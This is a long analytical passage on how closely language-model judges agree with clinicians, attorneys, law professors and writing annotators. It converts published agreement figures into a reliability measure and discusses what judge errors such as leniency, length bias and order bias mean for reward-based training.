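Other results suggest that this happens in practice. One study of clinical summaries found that judges were poor at detecting invented facts. On some measures, their scores correlated with experts' scores less well than those of BERTScore, an older automatic metric that compares the wording of two texts. In a study by Croxford and colleagues, however, judges and people agreed strongly on summaries of several documents. "Documentation" is therefore too broad a category for a developer to rely on.

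Judges have also accepted too many answers when grading extraction. When they graded models' predictions of ICD-10 codes, the standard codes for diagnoses, they confused chronic conditions with newly inferred ones and mishandled conditions from the patient's past. Li and colleagues report that these mistakes inflated the models' measured performance.

Agreement can also drop sharply when the material changes, as a policy's outputs do during training. Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.78 with human annotators when it checked ordinary medical concepts, but 0.24 when it checked concepts that researchers had altered.

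### HealthBench and MedHELM

Model judges of advice or reasoning are harder to evaluate because physicians disagree more. HealthBench (Arora and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) uses rubrics to score answers in open-ended health conversations, and 262 physicians took part in it. Li, Akhtar and colleagues report that macro F1 ranged from 0.572 to 0.706 between model and physician, and from 0.569 to 0.730 between two physicians.

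Macro F1 has a simple relationship to J if the grader marks criteria as "met" as often as the physicians do. Precision then equals recall for each verdict, so F1 is 1 − FNR for "met" and 1 − FPR for "not met". The average is

macro F1 = (2 − FNR − FPR) / 2 = (1 + J) / 2

which rearranges to

J = 2 × macro F1 − 1

This holds whatever share of the criteria the answers meet. Applied to HealthBench, it gives a J of 0.14 to 0.41 if the physicians are always right. The same calculation gives kappas of 0.14 to 0.46 for agreement between physicians. Dividing J by the square root of kappa corrects for the physicians' mistakes and raises J to between 0.39 and 0.61, provided that the lowest J goes with the lowest kappa and the highest J with the highest kappa. At these corrected values, if the judge's errors were purely random, a policy would need roughly three to seven times as many graded outputs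 as with a perfect judge.

The estimate is less accurate if the grader is more generous than the physicians. The shortcut gives 0.35 instead of the true 0.30 for the lenient judge in the earlier comparison of three judges with 83% agreement. The correction also assumes that the grader and the physicians make mistakes independently of each other.

These values of J apply to single criteria, while a HealthBench score adds up several. Random mistakes on separate criteria partly cancel in the total, so the reward may be more reliable than any one verdict, but mistakes that all favour the same answers won't cancel.

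MedHELM, another medical benchmark, recruited 49 clinicians from 14 specialties. It measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between outputs rather than between raters. The correlation was 0.47 between a jury of models and the clinicians, and 0.43 between clinicians. Converting these values into J would require a pass mark and a table of the resulting pass and fail verdicts.

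Disagreement among experts limits how precisely anyone can measure a judge's accuracy. Li, Akhtar and colleagues conclude from both benchmarks that this disagreement puts a ceiling on judges' performance, but GPT-4 exceeded that supposed ceiling on MT-Bench, and a jury also has the advantage of combining several ratings.

### Judges that are more lenient than clinicians

*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) gives enough detail to calculate J directly. Afrasyab deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 HealthBench conversations and had four models reply. A reply was appropriate if it acknowledged that information was missing, expressed uncertainty or asked a question, and inappropriate if it answered confidently as though nothing were missing.

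The same four models then judged all 200 replies. Two independent clinicians judged 50 of them without knowing which model had written each reply or what the judges had decided. The stricter clinician found 26 appropriate and 24 inappropriate, and the more lenient one found 35 and 15. The first two columns of figures below are calculated with the stricter clinician's judgments taken as correct, and the last row shows the more lenient clinician as another judge. The J values are calculated from the study's counts.

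| Rater | Inappropriate replies accepted | Appropriate replies rejected | J against the stricter clinician | J against the more lenient clinician |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 17 of 24 | 1 of 26 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16 of 24 | 2 of 26 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 12 of 24 | 2 of 26 | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| Grok 4.3 | 9 of 24 | 2 of 26 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| More lenient clinician | 11 of 24 | 2 of 26 | 0.46 | – |

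Measured against the stricter clinician, every judge wrongly accepted far more replies than it wrongly rejected. So did the more lenient clinician, who was a worse judge than Grok by that standard. Measured against the lenient clinician, only GPT-5.5 was clearly too generous. Afrasyab suggests that both clinicians may be following a defensible policy. One may want the model to ask before advising, while the other accepts conditional advice that admits uncertainty. If so, a developer has to choose a policy before interpreting a judge's error rate.

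The sample is too small to rank the judges. The 95% confidence interval for kappa runs from 0.04 to 0.45 for GPT-5.5 and from 0.30 to 0.77 for Grok. Kappa is almost the same as J here because the stricter clinician's verdicts were nearly balanced. Afrasyab, who founded the company that funded the study, was a third rater, but the figures above use only the two independent clinicians.

Some of the shortened questions were poor tests of caution. Of the 33 different prompts behind the 50 replies, Afrasyab judged that 14 could still be answered and that 7 were administrative or rewriting tasks. These prompts don't explain the judges' leniency. On all 50 replies, the judges' average approval rate was 21 percentage points higher than the rate by majority vote of the three human raters. On the 28 replies to clinical questions that lacked necessary information, it was 29 points higher.

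Adding judges helped less than it would have if their errors had been independent. All four accepted 8 of the 24 replies that the stricter clinician rejected, whereas with independent errors they would all have accepted only about 2. Requiring all four to approve a reply gives a J of 0.55, the same as using Grok alone. The judges agreed with each other on 88% of replies on average, but with the stricter clinician on only 64% to 78%, so a developer who checked them only against each other would have overestimated their accuracy.

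A judge may be especially lenient towards its own replies. GPT-5.5 approved 86% of its own replies, while the other three judges approved 70% of them on average. Adjusting for GPT-5.5's general leniency reduces this 16-point gap to about 11 points, though the margin of error for that model alone includes zero. Across all four models, judges favoured replies from their own provider by a statistically significant amount. Because each provider supplied only one model, the results can't show whether the judges favoured their provider or a familiar style.

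Two other studies suggest that model judges tend to be lenient. Afrasyab cites Philipp and colleagues, who found that judges of open-ended answers in German agreed with clinicians as closely as clinicians agreed with each other, but lacked clinical caution. In medical education, Li and colleagues describe a model that marked students' work leniently until it was explicitly instructed to be stricter. Some leniency may therefore be easy to correct, at least if experts are available to check how much the new instructions change the judge's scores.

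A policy can write a confident, complete-sounding answer to almost any question, so a judge that accepts such answers when information is missing might reward the policy for not asking for that information. Afrasyab did not train a model, so the study doesn't show whether one would learn not to ask.

### Grading diagnoses against an expert's answer

A judge has an easier task when it can compare a diagnosis with an expert's. Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, gave 300 cases from a public hospital in Johannesburg to panels of two senior specialists. Each panel agreed on a diagnosis and explained its reasoning. Using the panels' conclusions as a reference, a jury of three models, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, then scored ten models and the hospital's ward doctors on diagnostic accuracy, the list of alternative diagnoses, clinical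 reasoning and patient safety.

To compare the jury with human graders, the original panels also scored one model's diagnosis for each case on a scale of 1 to 5. A separate human panel re-scored 30 of these diagnoses under conditions close to the jury's, seeing the original panels' conclusions and the model's but no information about the patient. This tests whether a grader can recognise that two diagnoses are equivalent, but not whether the grader could have spotted a bad diagnosis without the reference.

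Bassett and colleagues report that the jury was stable and reliable across all their tests. They also calibrated its scores to those of the expert panels with isotonic regression, which fits a curve that shifts the jury's scores to match the panel's scale without reversing their order. Calibration can make a jury look closer to the first panel than an uncalibrated second panel does, so raw scores give a fairer comparison between the jury and the second panel.

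This type of calibration can correct a jury that is too lenient overall, but not one that ranks two diagnoses in the wrong order. Ranking errors are the more serious problem for GRPO.

The study also shows that an expert reference can be wrong. The two most senior panels reviewed both answers for 20 cases in which the expert panel and the models disagreed most, and their verdicts suggested that the models had outperformed the original panels. A judge that followed the reference would have penalised some of the better diagnoses. These 20 cases were chosen for extreme disagreement, so they can't show how often expert references are wrong in general.

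J can't be estimated from scores of 1 to 5 without a pass mark and counts of the scores on either side of it. The researchers chose 161 of the 300 cases because the models and the ward doctors strongly disagreed on them, so even an agreement rate from this study would be hard to apply elsewhere.

### Differences between criteria

A judge can agree with physicians on one aspect of an answer and disagree with them on another. *AI CONSILIUM* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies from July 2026 that compared judges with clinicians. Shi and colleagues collected ratings from more than 400 physicians on real cases from several hospitals, and these ratings differed substantially from those of AI evaluators. Williams and colleagues tested five judges on eleven criteria. Even the best judge reproduced the clinicians' ratings on only some criteria, and combining the judges into a jury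 improved agreement only slightly. Estimating J for either study would require counts of wrong acceptances and wrong rejections for each criterion.

Bokov and colleagues found similar differences in their own judge. Their benchmark covers second opinions written by language models on difficult published cases. Six physicians rated opinions on 110 of these cases from 0 to 3 on each of eight criteria. The researchers used 80 of the 110 cases in an automated search for better judge instructions for each criterion, then tested the results on the other 30. The table shows the average difference in points between the judge's scores and the physicians' on those 30 cases.

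| Criterion | Best initial instructions | Improved instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Management plan | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| Differential diagnosis | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| Factual grounding | 1.22 | 0.63 |
| Use of the patient's data | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Prioritising clinical problems | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Coherence of reasoning | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Safety | 1.00 | 1.07 |
| Final clinical conclusion | 1.67 | 1.67 |

The judge agreed with physicians most closely on management plans, which concern treatment, so clinical decisions aren't always harder for it to judge than documentation. A three-model jury in the review by Li and colleagues also did well on treatment, agreeing with experts on 90% of items about the adequacy and safety of lung cancer care. That jury's rubric set explicit standards for each item, and how clearly a rubric defines a good answer may matter as much as the subject.

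The judge agreed very poorly with physicians on the final conclusion. Its scores were off by 1.67 points on average, even though it had the reference diagnosis for this criterion. A judge that gave every output 1.5 would never be off by more than 1.5 points. The researchers describe their measure as a penalised error, so part of the 1.67 may come from failures to give a numerical score. They don't report how far the physicians differed from each other, so it is unclear whether another physician would have come closer.

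Better instructions halved the judge's error on factual grounding but did not reduce its error on safety. Training on this judge's safety scores would partly reward the policy for the judge's mistakes, but leaving them out would give the policy no direct reward for safe advice. Other evidence is also scarce. Of the 54 studies of clinical decision support that Li and colleagues reviewed, only eight evaluated treatment and five evaluated safety and quality of care.

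## Law: how often judges agree with lawyers

In *JudgmentBench*, a collection of attorneys' verdicts by Yang and colleagues, attorneys who compared long pieces of legal work agreed with each other only slightly more often than chance, and much of their agreement reflected a preference for the longer document. Law professors who compared answers of about 90 words agreed more often, but largely because they all tended to prefer language models' answers to those written by their colleagues. A developer training on a judge of legal work therefore has a less stable standard to check it against than most of the medical studies had.

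### How far attorneys agree with each other

The 30 tasks in *JudgmentBench* come from a private collection that Harvey, a legal AI company, built to resemble the work of large US law firms. Sixteen are transactional, such as redrafting an indemnification clause in the client's favour, and 14 concern litigation, such as drafting counterarguments to a summary judgment brief. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the outputs, following instructions to produce "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" work on six qualities, including analytical depth, precision and completeness. It wrote 50 versions at each level for every task. Because one model wrote everything, the comparisons are more like those in a training step than *GDPval*'s, which are between a model and a professional.

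The 51 attorneys had a median of ten years' experience and made 1,530 comparisons, with no option to declare a tie. They picked the output from the higher level 66.9% of the time. When attorneys compared the same two levels on the same task, each attorney's choice matched the majority of the others 66.2% of the time, and two individual attorneys favoured the same level 55.3% of the time. They usually saw different versions of the outputs, so the last two rates measure agreement on levels rather than on specific documents.

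If every attorney independently chose the higher level 66.9% of the time, two of them would agree on

0.669² + 0.331² = 55.7%

of comparisons, almost exactly the observed rate. The attorneys shared a mild preference for the higher level, and these data show no sign of a further shared standard. Even a judge that always picked the intended output would agree with an individual attorney on only 66.9% of comparisons.

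Attorneys with four to seven years' experience picked the intended output 74.3% of the time, compared with 55.7% for those with 20 years or more. The most experienced group had only seven attorneys, so a few individuals could account for the difference. If the difference is real, junior and senior lawyers would give a developer different training targets for the same memo.

### What a correlation over three levels can show

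For each task, Yang and colleagues pooled the attorneys' choices into a single ranking of the three levels, did the same with each judge's choices, and calculated the rank correlation between the two. They repeated this with rubric scores. The table gives the averages over the 30 tasks.

| Judge | Correlation from comparisons | Correlation from rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.375 | 0.200 |
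| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.611 | 0.242 |

These correlations are coarse because three levels can be ordered in only six ways. Without ties, the correlation for one task has to be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1. A few close votes may be enough to swap two neighbouring levels, which lowers a perfect correlation to 0.5. If a judge ordered the levels at random, its correlation would have a standard deviation of 0.71 on one task and 0.71/√30 = 0.13 when averaged over 30. Both rubric figures are within two standard deviations of zero, so they are hard to distinguish from chance. The two figures from comparisons are clearly above chance, but the gap between the models is less certain.

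Pooling also hides mistakes about individual outputs. The attorneys' pooled rankings followed the intended order closely, even though individual attorneys chose the lower level in a third of comparisons. In training, a judge has to choose between two particular memos, and it could likewise often choose the wrong one even if it ranks the levels well on average.

Estimating J against the attorneys requires the share of comparisons on which judge and attorney chose the same output, which the correlations don't provide. Someone could calculate it from the public dataset, but the attorneys agreed with each other so little that correcting for their mistakes would still be unreliable. A change of one percentage point in judge–attorney agreement would move J by 0.06.

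J against the intended order is easier to calculate, because for pairs J equals twice the accuracy minus 1. The J values below follow from the published accuracies, which count tied rubric scores as half right.

| Grader | Accuracy in comparisons | J | Accuracy from rubric scores | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attorneys | 66.9% | 0.34 | 54.2% | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 0.20 | 42.7% | −0.15 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 70.2% | 0.40 | 44.9% | −0.10 |
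| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.2% | 0.70 | 44.6% | −0.11 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.0% | 0.78 | 46.5% | −0.07 |
| Always choosing the longer output | 99.3% | 0.99 | – | – |

In comparisons, Claude Opus 4.8 recovered the intended order far better than the attorneys did. It may share the idea of "excellent" work that guided Claude Opus 4.6 when it wrote the outputs. A more serious problem is that a rule that only counts words (last row) beats every judge and every attorney. A high J against this order is therefore weak evidence that a judge can recognise good legal work.

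### How much of the preference went with length

The excellent outputs were typically about twice as long as the intermediate ones. Since the higher-level output was almost always the longer one, simply choosing the longer output would match an individual attorney's choices about 67% of the time, which is as often as attorneys matched the majority choice of their colleagues.

To test how much length mattered, Yang and colleagues asked 12 of the attorneys to judge 300 of their earlier pairs again. The excellent outputs stayed the same, but the model rewrote each weaker output to a word target that made it longer than the excellent one. The attorneys chose the excellent output 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3% in the original pairs.

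A simple model splits the original preference into two parts. Let L be the number of percentage points that the excellent output gains from being longer, and assume that it loses the same number when it is shorter. Let Q be the gain from everything else. Then

50 + Q + L = 70.3

50 + Q − L = 43.7

so L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0. The original preference was 20.3 points above chance, and 13.3/20.3 is about 66%. With outputs of equal length, the model predicts that attorneys would choose the excellent one 57% of the time. The estimate is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for length's share runs from about 44% to 94%.

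The attorneys weren't necessarily biased, since the new versions may have been better as well as longer. A longer memo may, for example, cover an exception that a shorter one misses. But the result is worrying for training either way. The model was asked only for more words, and attorneys preferred the new versions to the excellent outputs 56% of the time. A policy can easily learn to write more on every task, so length could become an exploitable error that the same attorneys might not catch in an evaluation.

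Attorneys seem to have preferred the longer output almost regardless of how much longer it was. They picked the higher level 64.0% of the time when the gap in length was smallest and 65.7% when it was largest, with slightly higher rates in between. If a policy were trained on this preference, an output would gain by being slightly longer than the others in its group. That would still be true after every update, so there would be no obvious length at which the outputs would stop growing.

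Model judges may share the attorneys' preference for length. Yang and colleagues tried to predict each grader's choices from surface features alone, such as word count, sentence length and the number of headings. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction, they reached 0.67 for the attorneys, 0.57 for GPT-5.4 and 0.75 for GPT-5.4-mini. GPT-5.4-mini also agreed with the attorneys more than GPT-5.4 did. Because its choices were the most predictable, some of that agreement may come from responding to the same surface features as the attorneys. If so, the usual correction for expert mistakes would overestimate its J.

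### Why rubric scores did worse

Attorneys using the rubrics for these tasks recovered the intended order only slightly better than chance, and all four judges in the table did slightly worse than chance, even though legal experts wrote the rubrics and other experts reviewed them. Rubrics should in principle help a judge rely less on general impressions such as length.

One reason is that the criteria seldom separated the outputs. When Yang and colleagues compared attorneys' scores for two quality levels on the same criterion, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties. GRPO rescales rewards within each group of outputs, so when the outputs differ on only a few criteria, those verdicts determine all the advantages, and one mistake by the judge can have a large effect.

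GPT-5.4 also deducted more points from the better outputs. The rubrics award points for what a good answer should contain and subtract points for faults such as hallucinations and irrelevant material.

| | Intermediate | Good | Excellent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average points awarded | 9.4 | 9.9 | 10.3 |
| Average points deducted | 1.9 | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| Total | 7.5 | 7.6 | 7.3 |

Without the deductions, GPT-5.4's average score was higher for the excellent level than for the intermediate one on 83% of tasks, up from 37% with them. Removing deductions made little difference to the attorneys' scores.

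A longer memo has more room for mistakes, so GPT-5.4 may have found real faults that attorneys missed, but it may also have counted faults that weren't there. Someone would have to check the deductions one by one to find out. Keeping the deductions in the reward could teach the policy to write less, but dropping them would favour longer outputs and remove the part of the reward that discourages invented citations.

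With only 30 tasks, most of the rubric results in the table are statistically compatible with chance, and the intended order may not be the true one. The negative J values therefore don't establish that rubric rewards would make a policy worse. The attorneys' rubric scores were also only moderately consistent, with a reliability of 0.442 on the 206 occasions when more than one attorney scored the same output.

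### Short answers about contract law

Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about judges in *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*. Sixteen professors from 14 US law schools wrote questions of the kind first-year students ask about contracts, and the researchers selected 40. The professors answered some of these, and two Google systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, answered all of them. NotebookLM had access to the course's casebook. The professors then made 2,918 comparisons without knowing who had written the answers. They preferred the model's answer to a professor's about 75% of the time.

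Salinas and colleagues wanted to rank more models than the professors had time to judge, so they tested Llama-4 Maverick as a substitute judge on 754 pairs of answers. For each professor, they removed that professor's votes, took the majority among the others, and checked how often the professor and the model matched it. The model matched the majority as often as the professor who agreed with it most, and more often than most of the other professors. They conclude that a language model judge can reliably extend the evaluation to new models, and they used Llama-4 Maverick for another 42,652 comparisons.

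Their chart shows each professor's rate of agreement with the majority next to the judge's. That supports the ranking of judge and professors, but calculating J would require error rates on pairs like those in training. The pairs in this test are a poor match because many compare a model's answer with a professor's. A judge that always chose the model's answer would agree with about 75% of the professors' individual votes on those pairs, and probably with the majority even more often. The judge was instructed to ignore signs of who wrote an answer, but it may not have succeeded. In training, one policy writes all the outputs, so recognising a model's style would not help. Agreement on pairs where both answers came from models would be a better test.

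The professors' agreement with each other has the same weakness. When they compared Gemini's answers with professors' answers, two professors chose the same answer about 77% of the time on policy questions, 68% on questions about cases or statutes, and 65% on questions about doctrine or hypothetical facts. Salinas and colleagues take this as evidence of a shared professional standard, because agreement tended to be well above a minimum they calculated from Gemini's win rate. This minimum is |1 − 2p|, where *p* is the share of professors who preferred Gemini's answer in a given pair of answers. But agreement can't fall below it, whatever the professors choose. If four professors split two against two, for example, the minimum is 0, but agreement is still 33%, because two of the six possible pairs of professors chose the same answer.

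A stricter baseline is the agreement expected if every professor independently chose Gemini at its average rate. Gemini won 74.2% of comparisons on hypothetical questions, so expected agreement is 0.742² + 0.258² = 62%. The observed 65% is barely higher, corresponding to a kappa of about 0.08. Kappa is about 0.09 for questions on cases and statutes, and between 0.35 and 0.40 for policy questions. These values are rough because the published agreement rates are averages over questions. They suggest that the professors shared a standard mainly on policy questions, which are the least likely to have a single correct answer. On factual questions, both answers may often have been right and differed only in style.

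The professors also flagged 3.5% of the models' answers as harmful to a student's learning. The test of the judge covered only preferences, so it doesn't show whether the judge would catch these answers.

Short answers may also be easier to judge than a firm's work. The models were told to write 50 to 108 words, and never more than 155, which left little room for padding. Even so, length predicted the professors' choices better than any other textual feature Salinas and colleagues measured, though these features explained only part of the preference for models. A judge can also consider every claim in a 90-word answer. A memo on a long agreement can fail by omitting one clause, and a judge can catch the omission only if it has evidence that the clause exists. The judges in *JudgmentBench* received only selected passages from the documents. The attorneys could open the complete documents,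 but their median time per comparison was 1.9 minutes, too little to check a long memo against its sources.

### Mediation and human rights cases

Two smaller studies tested language model judges on narrower legal questions. In *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), language models played the mediator and the parties in Chinese civil disputes. Three language models, including the default model for those roles, then rated on five-point scales how satisfied the parties were, how far they had reached consensus, and how likely the dispute was to end in court. For each measure, three legal experts rated 50 mediations.

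The researchers compared each judge with the majority of three experts but compared the experts with each other in pairs. This favours the judges, because a majority is more reliable than one expert. A simple model shows by how much. Suppose there are two equally common labels, and the experts are equally accurate and make independent mistakes. If κ is the kappa between two experts, each expert's J is √κ, and the J of a majority of three is (3√κ − κ√κ)/2. Multiplying these gives the kappa that a fourth expert should reach with the majority:

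(3κ − κ²) / 2

| Measure | Kappa between two experts | Kappa between judge and majority | Expected for a fourth expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 0.344 | 0.229 to 0.358 | 0.46 |
| Consensus | 0.529 | 0.519 to 0.541 | 0.65 |
| Litigation risk | 0.613 | 0.672 to 0.704 | 0.73 |

If we compare the first two columns of figures, the judges look about as good as an expert, and better on litigation risk. They fall short of the last column on all three measures, though only slightly on litigation risk. That column is only a guide because the real scales had five levels, which is also why these kappas can't be converted into J.

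Satisfaction is the hardest of the three measures to use as a reward, because it concerns the feelings of simulated people and even the experts agreed poorly about it. On consensus, the judges' kappas with each other were 0.82 to 0.91, far higher than their kappas with the experts, so a panel of judges would probably repeat many of a single judge's mistakes.

Agreement was lower still in Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*. They used ten cases where the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation. Two automatic methods and one legal expert each picked out the passages that seemed to explain the finding. A second expert then decided whether each set supported the finding and whether it was sufficient to reach it. Three language model judges, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8×7B and Gemma 2 27B, answered the same questions about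 the 30 sets.

Their kappas with the second expert ranged from −0.23 to 0.40. Llama had the highest, on whether the passages were sufficient, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.71. Adding some of the expert's assessments as examples lowered Llama's kappa to 0.30 and raised Gemma's from −0.03 to 0.20. With so few sets, neither change is reliable.

These were yes-or-no questions, so a table of the judges' wrong acceptances and wrong rejections would give J directly. Kappa is only a rough substitute because the expert rejected most of the automatically chosen passages. The judges were compared with only one expert, so we can't correct for that expert's mistakes. All three judges date from 2023 or 2024, and newer models might do much better, particularly since many of the passages were broken fragments such as "stated that, based", which should be easy to reject.

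## Writing: how often judges agree with writers and readers

A judge's accuracy on creative writing depends on whose verdict counts as correct. Claude 3.7 Sonnet picked the story with more Reddit votes 73% of the time. Fourteen language models agreed with trained annotators 54% of the time on average, on pairs screened for grammatical and factual errors. Leading models picked the better version only about 40% of the time on a set built from model-written paragraphs and professional writers' edits of them. For pairs judged with accuracy *q*, J is 2q − 1, so the J values for these three results are 0.46, 0.08 and about −0.2.

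### Stories ranked by Reddit votes

In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) compiled 2,480 pairs of stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users answer a shared prompt with short fiction. The story with more upvotes counts as the better one. The researchers dropped stories with fewer than ten votes and pairs whose votes differed by less than 25%. They kept a pair only if the winner was posted later and so had less time to collect votes. The longer story won in 65% of the remaining pairs, so they removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often.

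Ten language models judged the pairs without special training, and their accuracy ranged from 58% for Llama 3.1 8B (J = 0.16) to 73% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (J = 0.46). Reward models trained on 43,827 older pairs from the same forum reached 78% (J = 0.56), and *UniCreative* (2026) reports 80.7% for a later reward model (J = 0.61). When Fein and colleagues trained a small reward model on pairs they had not balanced for length, it levelled off at 70% and strongly preferred the longer story in most cases.

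Upvotes pool the opinions of many readers, so they can't be used to measure how often two readers agreed or to correct J for readers' mistakes. People also upvote for social reasons, not just for quality.

A follow-up came closer to training conditions. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and one of the trained reward models picked the best and worst for each prompt. Crowd workers, 10 to 13 per pair, chose the reward model's best story 57% of the time and its worst 41%. Excluding the remaining 2%, the reward model's accuracy was 58% and its J was 0.16, down from 0.56 on the Reddit pairs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet performed at chance.

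Part of this drop comes from comparing the reward model with individual workers, whose votes are noisier than a pooled count. But the test was also easy in one respect, because the best and worst of 64 stories should be further apart than two outputs in a typical training group.

### Pairs without plain faults

In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate style. Twenty language models answered prompts in 51 categories, from poems and fantasy to product manuals, and an automatic filter removed about 15% of the answers for serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or ignoring the prompt. Eleven annotators with experience evaluating creative work trained for eight hours, then scored the remaining answers from 0 to 3, where 2 meant competent but predictable and 3 meant creative enough to publish. The resulting benchmark, WritingPreferenceBench, includes a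 pair of answers only if at least two of three annotators agreed on which was better and the scores differed by at least one point. It has 1,200 English pairs and 600 Chinese pairs.

| Grader | English accuracy | J | Chinese accuracy | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao 1.5 Pro | 68.7% | 0.37 | 62.5% | 0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.7% | 0.31 | 62.7% | 0.25 |
| Claude 4 Opus | 61.0% | 0.22 | 56.0% | 0.12 |
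| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.3% | −0.01 | 52.0% | 0.04 |
| OpenAI o3 | 48.1% | −0.04 | 42.0% | −0.16 |
| Qwen3-235B | 46.4% | −0.07 | 50.5% | 0.01 |
| Best trained reward model | 81.8% | 0.64 | 73.3% | 0.47 |

Many of the judges differed from chance, although Ying and colleagues describe their average of 53.9% as indistinguishable from it. With 1,200 pairs, a judge that guessed would usually score within three points of 50%. In English, nine of the 14 judges scored above that range and one scored below it. On the Chinese pairs, four judges scored clearly below chance, so they tended to prefer the texts the annotators liked less.

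The paper also reports 81.8% accuracy for reward models that write out their reasoning. That was the best of three such models, and the other two reached 57% and 63% in English. The best result still shows that a model can predict these annotators' preferences much better than most prompted judges do.

The texts were only loosely matched in length. The preferred English texts averaged 1,450 words and the others 840, although the medians were closer, at 962 and 792. Some pairs also differed obviously in quality. The preferred texts scored 2.9 on average and the others 1.6. The median score of the others was 2, or competent but predictable, so many must have scored close to 1, which the scoring guide describes as having rigid templates and awkward word choice. Because annotators agreed on these pairs, accuracy would probably be even lower on a policy's ordinary outputs.

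Newer models haven't done much better. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* retested judges on a sample of this benchmark, presenting every pair in both orders. Some judges often chose the first text both times, or the second text both times. Such a pair counts as half right, so we can calculate each judge's accuracy on the pairs where it chose the same text in both orders.

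| Judge | Accuracy | Pairs where the verdict changed with the order | Accuracy on the other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 63.9% | 21.3% | 68% |
| GLM-5.1 | 59.1% | 17.9% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Max | 58.8% | 43.0% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58.4% | 62.0% | 72% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 55.9% | 10.6% | 57% |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.7% | 46.0% | 55% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.1% | 78.7% | 55% |

J runs from 0.02 to 0.28, but judges with similar scores can affect training very differently. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was right 72% of the time when it gave the same verdict in both orders, and most of its errors came from the order of the texts. If a developer randomises the order, those errors are close to random and mainly slow training down. Kimi-K2.6 rarely changed its verdict when the order changed, so its errors reflect stable preferences that the annotators didn't share, and a policy could learn to satisfy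 them. A rubric raised GPT-5.2 to 57.2% and made little difference to the others.

### Why plain faults are easier to judge than style

Nearly every reader counts a spelling mistake or a plot contradiction against a text, so the judge only has to detect it. When neither text has such errors, the judge has to weigh qualities such as restraint against vividness, and it can weigh them differently from the annotators even if it detects them all.

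Human raters also agree less when the writing has few faults. In *Constrained Semantic Decompression in LLMs through Persian Proverb-Conditioned Story Generation* (2026), three graduate students rated 80 stories, half by people and half by GPT-4.1. Their ratings had a reliability of 0.88 for how well a story fitted its proverb but only 0.48 for fluency. The paper attributes the lower figure to modern models seldom making grammatical errors. Because the stories differed little in fluency, most of the variation in their fluency ratings was noise.

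This matters in training because a policy soon stops making plain faults. Suppose a judge is right on 95% of pairs in which one text has a plain fault and on 54% of the others. (Ying and colleagues cite 95% as the accuracy of reward models on RewardBench, a test that emphasises factual errors and unsafe answers.) If 60% of pairs contain such a fault, overall accuracy is

0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.54 = 79%

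and J is 0.57. Once only 10% do, accuracy is 58% and J is 0.16. By the 1/J² rule, the judge would go from needing 3 times as many graded outputs as a perfect judge to needing 38 times as many, though nothing about the judge has changed.

It is harder to say how much of the gap between the two benchmarks comes from removing faults. DeepSeek-R1 scored 71% on the Reddit pairs and 49% on the English pairs in WritingPreferenceBench, and o4-mini scored 70% and 57%. But Fein and colleagues read 50 of their Reddit pairs and found that errors and incoherence did not generally distinguish the losing stories. Winners more often had a twist or a good joke. The benchmarks also differ in who wrote the text, since people wrote the Reddit stories and language models wrote the text in WritingPreferenceBench. Fein and colleagues also chose the best of several prompts for each family of judges, including some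 that asked which story would get more upvotes. Nobody has tested the same judges on the same kind of text with and without the faults.

### Edits and preferences of professional writers

Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, combined five datasets into a benchmark of 4,729 judgments. Experts supplied the verdicts for four datasets and crowd workers for the fifth. They also trained a reward model on 1,000 paragraphs drafted by a language model, each paired with a professional writer's edit. The table shows accuracy in percent. The last column is for Pangram, a commercial tool that detects AI-written text and does not assess quality.

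| Texts compared | GPT-4o | o3 | Trained reward model | AI detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model's text and a person's | 7.5 | 67.7 | 99.8 | 100.0 |
| Long texts, by models or people | 56.2 | 85.4 | 80.6 | 72.6 |
| Models' paragraphs and professional edits | 37.8 | 41.4 | 72.6 | 56.5 |
| Two texts by skilled writers | 47.7 | 67.5 | 67.3 | 47.3 |
| Chatbot answers, judged by crowd workers | 55.4 | 59.6 | 51.0 | 48.4 |
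| Average | 40.9 | 64.3 | 74.3 | 65.0 |

GPT-4o has a J of −0.85 in the first row, the lowest in any of these studies. In an example from the paper, a language model praised the emotional depth of a model-written paragraph and preferred it to one by Annie Ernaux, a Nobel laureate in literature. The detector's perfect score shows that the reference verdict always favoured the human text, so this row mostly measures whether a judge favours or disfavours AI writing. Knowing that is of little use when one policy writes every output. Without this row, GPT-4o averages 49%, o3 63% and the reward model 68%.

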